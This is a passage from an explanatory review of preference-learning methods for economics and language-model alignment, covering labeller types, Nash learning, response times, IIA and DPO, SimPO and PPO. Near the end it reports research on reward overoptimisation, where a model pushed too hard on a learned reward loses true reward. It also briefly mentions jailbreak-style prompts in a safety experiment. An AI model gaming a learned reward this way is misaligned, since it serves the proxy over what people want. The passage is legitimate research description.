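To learn types, Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a language model, one for each type, and alternate between two steps:

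1. For each labeller, work out the probability that she belongs to each type, from how well each copy predicts her answers.
2. Retrain each copy with DPO, weighting every labeller's answers by the probability that she belongs to that copy's type.

Suppose two types of labeller are equally common. If the first type's copy of the model gives each of a labeller's three answers a probability of 0.8, and the second type's copy gives each 0.4, the probability that she belongs to the first type is 89%.

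They tested the method on simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person answered only one question. The table shows how often the best-matching model predicted a new comparison correctly:

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Types learned from pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
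| Types learned from choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| True types known, with more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three options helped with the opposites, as the theorem predicts, but most of the gap to the last row remained. The third personality did better with one model for everyone. The method also requires the developer to guess the number of types and train a model for each, and a poor starting point can produce a poor solution.

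A chatbot may also not know a new user's type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares learning types to moving from an election with one winner to one with several. If the developer can release only one model, someone has to choose a compromise. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the model that minimises the largest loss any group suffers compared with having its own model. For simulated people based on opinion polls in four countries, this reduced the worst-off group's loss from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73.

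Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single model but have it estimate a range of utilities for each answer. An answer that half of people love and half hate wins about half of its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike, whereas one that everyone finds mediocre beats the bad rivals and loses to the good ones. In their 2023 experiments, on data in which some labellers judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, the method detected where these goals conflicted. When prompts were designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, penalising answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to give harmful replies the higher score.

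Knowing that an answer divides people doesn't show who likes it. The estimated range also depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the labellers, no method that minimises an average loss can reliably learn how much the utility gap between two answers varies from person to person.

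### Preferences as a game

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use utility. A preference model takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Developers then look for a language model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other language model. Such a language model is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two language models each give an answer and people pick the winner.

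In the cycle where each answer beats the next by two-thirds to one-third, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. The shares differ when the margins are unequal. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 70% prefer 2 to 3, and 55% prefer 3 to 1. The solution gives answer 1 57% of the time, answer 2 14% and answer 3 29%. People would prefer this mixture to any fixed answer exactly half the time.

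The same solution already existed in voting theory, where it is called a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning leads to a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random. If one alternative wins a majority against each of the others, the lottery always picks it, so it picks blue for the five people and their colours.

They tested this by fine-tuning copies of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of the three colours. The copy trained with a reward model almost always answered "red", but it switched to "blue" when green, which was nobody's favourite, was removed from the options. The copy trained with a version of Nash learning answered "blue" in both cases. When preferences formed a cycle, this copy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained copy settled on one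 arbitrary colour. These experiments confirm the theory in a very simple case, with one prompt and three one-word answers.

The lottery depends only on pair frequencies, so it picks A every time whether the 90 comparisons came from North or South. For the same reason, a slim majority with weak preferences always overrules a large minority with strong ones, as would happen with the college applicants. Like any learner that doesn't assume transitivity, the method also needs more comparisons.

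### Response times as a measure of strength

People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency to estimate average utility from anonymous labellers who each answer only once.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often use for quick decisions, assumes that a labeller's leaning towards one answer or the other fluctuates randomly as she thinks, but drifts at an average speed v proportional to the difference in utility between the answers. She answers when her leaning reaches b in favour of one answer or −b in favour of the other. If we ignore response times, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a utility gap of 2bv.

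For the college applicants, let b = 1 and let positive v favour the campus answer. High-income customers have v = 0.5 and take 0.92 units of time on average to choose, while low-income customers have v = −5 and take 0.20. The average of v is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.6, which favours the grant answer even though that answer loses 58% of the comparisons.

A learner doesn't know anyone's v, but Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted average of the choices equals the average v. Quick answers get large weights, and very slow ones get weights close to zero. The weights depend on b, which the method estimates mainly from the fastest answers. In simulations and on data from an experiment where people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, the method did as well as a version that was given b. An estimate from choices alone had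 an error that more data did not remove.

The method assumes that everyone has the same b, meaning they are equally cautious. If low-income applicants answered quickly because they were in a hurry, it would overestimate the strength of their preferences. It also treats v as comparable between people, so someone who simply thinks faster has more influence. Long answers take time to read whatever the labeller thinks of them. Echenique and colleagues discuss a correction for such delays, but reading may take up most of the recorded time. Standard data sets for training language models don't yet record response times, though collecting them would be easy.

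Developers can also ask labellers how strong each preference is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses data graded this way and by default treats the grades as equally spaced, which brings back the problems with rating scales.

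## How do the surveys compare the models?

The surveys of preference learning differ in their recommendations, partly because they cover different kinds of data. Few of their conclusions are based on experiments that compare one family of models with another.

### How the surveys divide the field

In their 2010 introduction, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz sort methods by task, using the three ranking problems described earlier, and by technique. The techniques are learning a utility function, learning a relation, assuming a particular structure such as a lexicographic order, and copying from similar cases. In the last of these, a learner finds the few travellers most like a new one and averages their rankings. Suppose three such travellers rank their options train, bus, car; train, car, bus; and bus, train, car. The average positions are 1.3 for the train, 2 for the bus and 2.7 for the car. This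 technique assumes only that similar people have similar preferences, so it needs no theory of choice. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz report that the literature contains every combination of task and technique, and they recommend none of them overall.

Benavoli and Azzimonti first divide the data into comparisons of objects, comparisons of labels, and choices. For each type of data, they distinguish models by their explanation of why a chooser might seem inconsistent. They leave out reinforcement learning from preferences and methods for finding a consensus within a group.

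Christian Wirth and colleagues surveyed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2017. They distinguish methods by whether the learner uses comparisons of behaviour to build a utility function, a preference relation or a policy. Timo Kaufmann and colleagues' later survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback is organised by stage, from collecting feedback to training a reward model and then a policy.

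Stanford University's textbook, by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, covers pooling in more depth than the others, with one chapter on combining the preferences of people who disagree and another on whose preferences should count. Raheja and Pochhi cover only language models. They classify training methods by the preference model they use, by what keeps the trained model close to the original, and by whether the training data are fixed in advance.

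Purchases get little attention in these works. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz count buying a DVD as a sign that the customer likes the film, but don't use its price or the customer's budget. The Stanford textbook's outline includes auctions but no chapter on purchases at varying prices. A reader with shopping data therefore has to turn to economists' surveys, which contain little about ratings or clicks.

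### A utility function or a relation?

According to Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz, a preference relation is easier to train than a utility function because each comparison serves directly as an example, but it is harder to turn into a ranking because its predictions may form a cycle. Their encyclopedia entry, *Learning from preferences*, adds that a utility function forces all alternatives to be comparable.

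The entry also describes a "calibrated" ranking, which neither approach provides by itself. Such a ranking has a zero point that separates acceptable alternatives from unacceptable ones. It would therefore show whether Ann would want to watch either film, which comparing the films does not.

Benavoli and Azzimonti favour utility functions. They accept that we don't know whether a given person's preferences are transitive, but they argue that modelling the causes of apparent irrationality, such as noise or conflicting utilities, is more insightful and accurate than assuming the person is simply irrational.

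Transitivity can save a lot of data. If ten alternatives have nothing in common and the chooser's preferences may be cyclic, a learner has to ask about all 45 pairs. If her preferences are transitive and she makes no mistakes, a good sorting procedure never needs more than 22 questions.

Gaussian processes show where the saving comes from, because they can represent either kind of preference. Only the formula for the similarity between two comparisons changes. Let k(x, y) be the similarity between two alternatives. The similarity between comparing x with y and comparing x′ with y′ is then:

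- k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(y, x′) for a utility function
- k(x, x′)k(y, y′) − k(x, y′)k(y, x′) for a relation that may be intransitive

Suppose A, B and C are completely dissimilar, so k is 1 between an alternative and itself and 0 otherwise. For the comparisons "A or B" and "A or C", the utility formula gives 1 and the relation formula gives 0. After A beats B, the learner with a utility function predicts a higher chance that A will beat C, while the other learner's prediction doesn't change.

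### What the head-to-head tests found

Benavoli and Azzimonti tested a utility model against two standard classifiers on simulated data. Their fictional Alice now cares about humidity as well as temperature. Each learner saw 130 of her comparisons and predicted 60 others, and the researchers repeated this 50 times with new random pairs:

| | Gaussian process with a utility function | Ordinary Gaussian process classifier | Small neural network |
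|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons predicted correctly | 95% | 86% | 85% |
| Comparisons implied by transitivity predicted correctly | 100% | 94% | 94% |

The second row uses cases where the training data showed that Alice preferred x to y and y to z, and the learner had to predict her choice between x and z. With 130 comparisons, the classifiers still got 6% of these cases wrong. This error rate quantifies the warning that a model of a preference relation needs a substantial amount of data to learn transitivity, but only for one simulated person.

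The test favours the utility model because a utility function generated Alice's answers. It also leaves out the most informative rival, a Gaussian process with the formula for intransitive relations. Besides transitivity, the two classifiers lacked a built-in rule that "x over y" and "y over x" are opposites, so the researchers had to train them on every comparison in both orders. The lack of this rule may explain some of the nine-point gap.

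In an earlier comparison on ten data sets, Hüllermeier and colleagues instead found that pairwise classifiers were about as accurate as linear utility functions. The rankings in that comparison came from sorting numbers, so they were transitive too. Neither test shows which approach is better for people whose preferences really are cyclic.

Benavoli and Azzimonti's tests on real data show that utility models can be useful, but they don't show that relations would do worse. In a survey of 91 Dutch students who ranked six gaming platforms, a Plackett–Luce model with flexible utilities put 69% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Benavoli and Azzimonti also treated tennis matches as comparisons and trained a model on about 4,400 results. It correctly predicted the winners of 71.7% of the first-round matches they tested at the 2024 Australian Open and 72.4% at the French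 Open, the same percentages as the bookmakers' odds. Tennis results aren't anyone's preferences, but the bookmakers' odds are a harder benchmark than guessing.

Another experiment tested the idea that conflicting utilities can explain choices. A student looked at three ellipses at a time and kept those that were close to circular or well aligned with the axes, and could keep several when the criteria conflicted. After training on 90% of the student's 160 choices, a model with two utilities correctly predicted the student's decision on 84% of the ellipses in the remaining 10%. But the experimenters had told the student to use two criteria, so the result doesn't show how often people have conflicting utilities when nobody gives them criteria.

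### Is IIA an acceptable simplification?

The Stanford textbook presents independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as a useful simplification. A general distribution over rankings of ten alternatives has about 3.6 million probabilities, whereas a model with IIA needs only nine utility differences. In its conclusion, the textbook warns that IIA "fails systematically when preferences are heterogeneous across users or contexts". This is more serious than a loss of accuracy, because more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

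The book also treats IIA as a value judgement. According to the teaching slides for its chapter on whose preferences count, assuming IIA imposes structure on which preferences are valid. Suppose a tired customer picks the default when a form offers twenty insurance plans but compares prices when it offers three. A model with IIA can represent this difference only as noise. This objection to IIA seems fair, though a model that treats both choices as equally good evidence of what she wants could also serve her badly.

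*RLHF and IIA* (2023), a paper on training language models, argues that the IIA assumption has held back new ways of asking for feedback and can lead training to reward answers people don't prefer. The second problem can arise in the same way as with the red and blue buses. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short explanation to a formal proof, but labellers choose from the proof and two equally good versions of the explanation. Each version gets 30% of the choices and the proof gets 40%. A logit model fitted to these choices gives the proof a reward 0.29 higher than either explanation, so training for high reward would favour the answer most people like less.

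Comparing answers in pairs avoids the problem, since the explanation then beats the proof. IIA is therefore a reasonable simplification for predicting further choices between similar pairs, but it is risky when the learner changes the set of options. Raheja and Pochhi list cyclic preferences and differences between labellers as violations of the Bradley–Terry model, yet their suggested default method relies on that model.

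### Which method for language models?

Raheja and Pochhi suggest simple preference optimisation (SimPO) as the default for most developers. Like DPO, it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, but it measures an answer's reward by the average log-probability of its tokens (pieces of text) and doesn't use the original model. Averaging is meant to stop long answers from having an advantage. If training raises the probability of every token by 10%, DPO's reward rises by 0.95β for a 10-token answer and 1.91β for a 20-token answer, while SimPO's rises by 0.095β for both.

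Raheja and Pochhi recommend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in classic RLHF, when the comparisons cover too few kinds of answer. With PPO, the language model generates new answers during training and a reward model scores them. If only 1% of the answers in the data included a worked example, a language model that always included one would give such answers 100 times as often as the data do. If none did, direct preference optimisation (DPO) would have no evidence about such answers. Raheja and Pochhi cite a 2024 theorem by Song and colleagues, under which methods such as DPO need data that cover every possible policy, while methods such as PPO need data that cover only the best one. PPO still needs a reward model that scores the new answers correctly.

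The survey contains no experiments of its own, and its table of results is weak evidence for SimPO. For Llama 3 8B, it reports scores of 31.5% for SimPO, 28.4% for PPO and 25.1% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. But the only citation beside the PPO score is a paper from 2022, and Llama 3 was released in 2024. The survey also attributes "mode collapse", in which a model's answers lose their variety, to too strong a penalty for diverging from the original model in one place and too weak a penalty in another.

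Some of the results it cites have a firmer basis in experiments. Hamish Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that better preference data improved performance by 8%, while using PPO instead of DPO improved it by 2.5%. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier measured what happens when developers optimise too hard for a learned reward. The survey presents their results as a theorem, but they are curves fitted to experiments. One curve describes best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest learned reward:

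true reward = d₀ + d₁√KL − d₂KL,

where KL is the divergence from the original model and the ds are constants. If d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.1, the true reward peaks at a divergence of 25 and is back where it started at 100, although the learned reward keeps rising. The survey gives this formula for reinforcement learning as well, but Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve there, which also rises and then falls. Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern with DPO.

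In the survey's classification, SimPO, DPO and PPO all use the Bradley–Terry model, so choosing between them doesn't change what a developer assumes about the people who gave the comparisons. A developer who worries about those assumptions has to change the data or the preference model.

### Stated and observed choices

The Stanford textbook describes pairwise comparisons as reliable but expensive to collect, and signals such as clicks as cheap but noisy. Stated preferences can be unreliable. For example, economists have measured hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the offer is real.

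John List and Craig Gallet reviewed 29 experimental studies in 2001 and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3 on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues combined 83 observations from 28 studies that used the same procedure for hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was only 1.35. The distribution was very skewed, which helps explain why an average can be so much higher. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 8, their median would be 1.35 and their mean about 2.7.

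Exaggeration doesn't change a ranking if people exaggerate every value by the same factor. But Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods. Suppose someone says she would pay 27 euros for a jacket and 30 euros to protect a forest. If she exaggerates by a factor of 1.35 for the jacket and 2 for the forest, the real values are 20 and 15 euros, so she actually values the jacket more.

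Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price. That supports asking people to compare options, though the researchers warned that their results depended heavily on the statistical model. Real stakes don't remove every problem either, since the preference reversals between bets persisted when people played for money.

### The models side by side

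| Model family | Data needed | Assumption about the chooser | Source of inconsistency | What unlimited data identify | What the data could refute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference tests | Purchases, prices and budgets | Buys the best affordable bundle; more is better | None allowed, but an index measures violations | Rankings implied by the purchases | Any stable utility in which more is better | Easy to pass if budgets rarely cross |
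| Margin methods and UTA | Comparisons or a short ranking, with features | Utility has a given shape | Slips | Often a set of utility functions | The assumed shape | An arbitrary rule picks one function from the set |
| Gaussian process utility | Comparisons with features | Similar alternatives have similar utility | Random errors, or gaps too small to notice | Utility gaps relative to the noise or threshold | A single utility, if cycles persist | A wrong error model distorts the utility |
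| Learned relation | Many comparisons | Similar pairs get similar answers | Noise or cyclic taste | The chance of each answer | Very little | May predict cycles |
| Mallows | Rankings or comparisons | One central ranking | Random swaps | The central ranking and the noise level | Equal error rates for neighbours | Ignores the size of gaps |
| Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce | Choices or rankings | Fixed utilities and IIA | Independent Gumbel noise | Utility gaps relative to the noise | Odds that stay the same on every menu | Misjudges near-duplicates |
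| General random utility | Choices from many menus | Some distribution over rankings | Noise or changing tastes | Choice frequencies, but not always the distribution | Regularity | Imprecise predictions |
| Context-dependent utility | Choices from menus of different sizes | Alternatives change each other's utility | The menu, plus noise | The effect of each alternative on each other one | Effects that add up | Pairs alone don't predict larger menus |
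| Limited attention | One person's choices from overlapping menus | Takes the best alternative she notices | Overlooked alternatives | Preferences shown by reversals | A stable preference, if the inferred ones form a cycle | Learns nothing from a consistent chooser |
| Reward learning | Demonstrations, corrections or comparisons of behaviour | Acts roughly in line with her goals and known beliefs | Boltzmann noise or a specified bias | At best, rewards up to changes that don't affect behaviour | A specific model of planning | Mistakes can look like preferences |
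| Types of people | Several answers each, or choices among three | Each person belongs to a type | Differences between people, plus noise | The types and their shares, under further conditions | One utility for everyone | Someone must guess the number of types |
| Nash learning and maximal lotteries | Shares of people who prefer each answer | Almost nothing | Disagreement | Answers that no rival beats on average | Nothing about individuals | Ignores the strength of preferences |

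### Choosing a model for three shopping trips

A shop has three records of one customer's purchases of coffee and tea:

| Price of coffee | Price of tea | Coffee bought | Tea bought | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The manager wants to predict what the customer would buy with a budget of 7 if coffee cost 1 and tea cost 3. Revealed preference analysis is the natural starting point because the records include prices and budgets. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom. At the new prices, she could again afford 4 units of coffee and 1 of tea. If she bought more than 1 unit of tea, her new bundle would have cost less than 6 on the first trip, and the two purchases would contradict each other. So a consistent customer would buy at most 1 unit of tea.

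A more precise prediction requires assuming a shape for her utility function. The function √a + √b, where a is coffee and b is tea, fits all three trips exactly and predicts 5.25 units of coffee and 0.58 of tea. A linear function doesn't fit, because she bought both goods at three different price ratios and a buyer with linear utility would do so at only one. Other nonlinear functions also fit, so the limit of 1 unit is more reliable than the figure of 0.58.

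Even the limit depends on her being consistent, which the three trips barely test. The third trip's budget contains the other two, so only the first two purchases could have conflicted. As in the earlier two-trip test, eight in nine random choosers would have passed. The manager would learn more from another trip whose budget crosses the earlier ones than from a more sophisticated model.

### Choosing a model for the 90 comparisons

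Suppose a website has the 90 comparisons and plans to offer A, B and C together. If it only needs to decide which to list first, the choice of model hardly matters. Counting wins, the Kemeny ranking, Bradley–Terry, probit and Mallows all give the order A, B, C. Predicting how many people will choose A is harder:

| Model | A's predicted share of choices from all three |
|---|---|
| Context-dependent utility | 0–100% |
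| Any random utility model | 47–67% |
| Plackett–Luce | 57% |
| Thurstone's Case V | 59% |
| Mallows | 59% |

Plackett–Luce is a sensible first guess if the alternatives are clearly different. If B and C are near-duplicates, they will probably split their supporters, and A's share may be higher than Plackett–Luce predicts. The website should then record actual choices from the full menu. With 300 choices, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. A share of 75% would be strong evidence against every random utility model. A share of 57% would fit Plackett–Luce, but distinguishing it from the 59% predicted by the Mallows model would take more than 9,000 choices, which is hardly worthwhile for a difference of two points.

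If the answers came from 90 people with fixed rankings, and the new visitors are similar, the full menu would also show what percentage of people rank A last. That percentage is A's share minus 47 percentage points, or about 10% if A's share is 57%.
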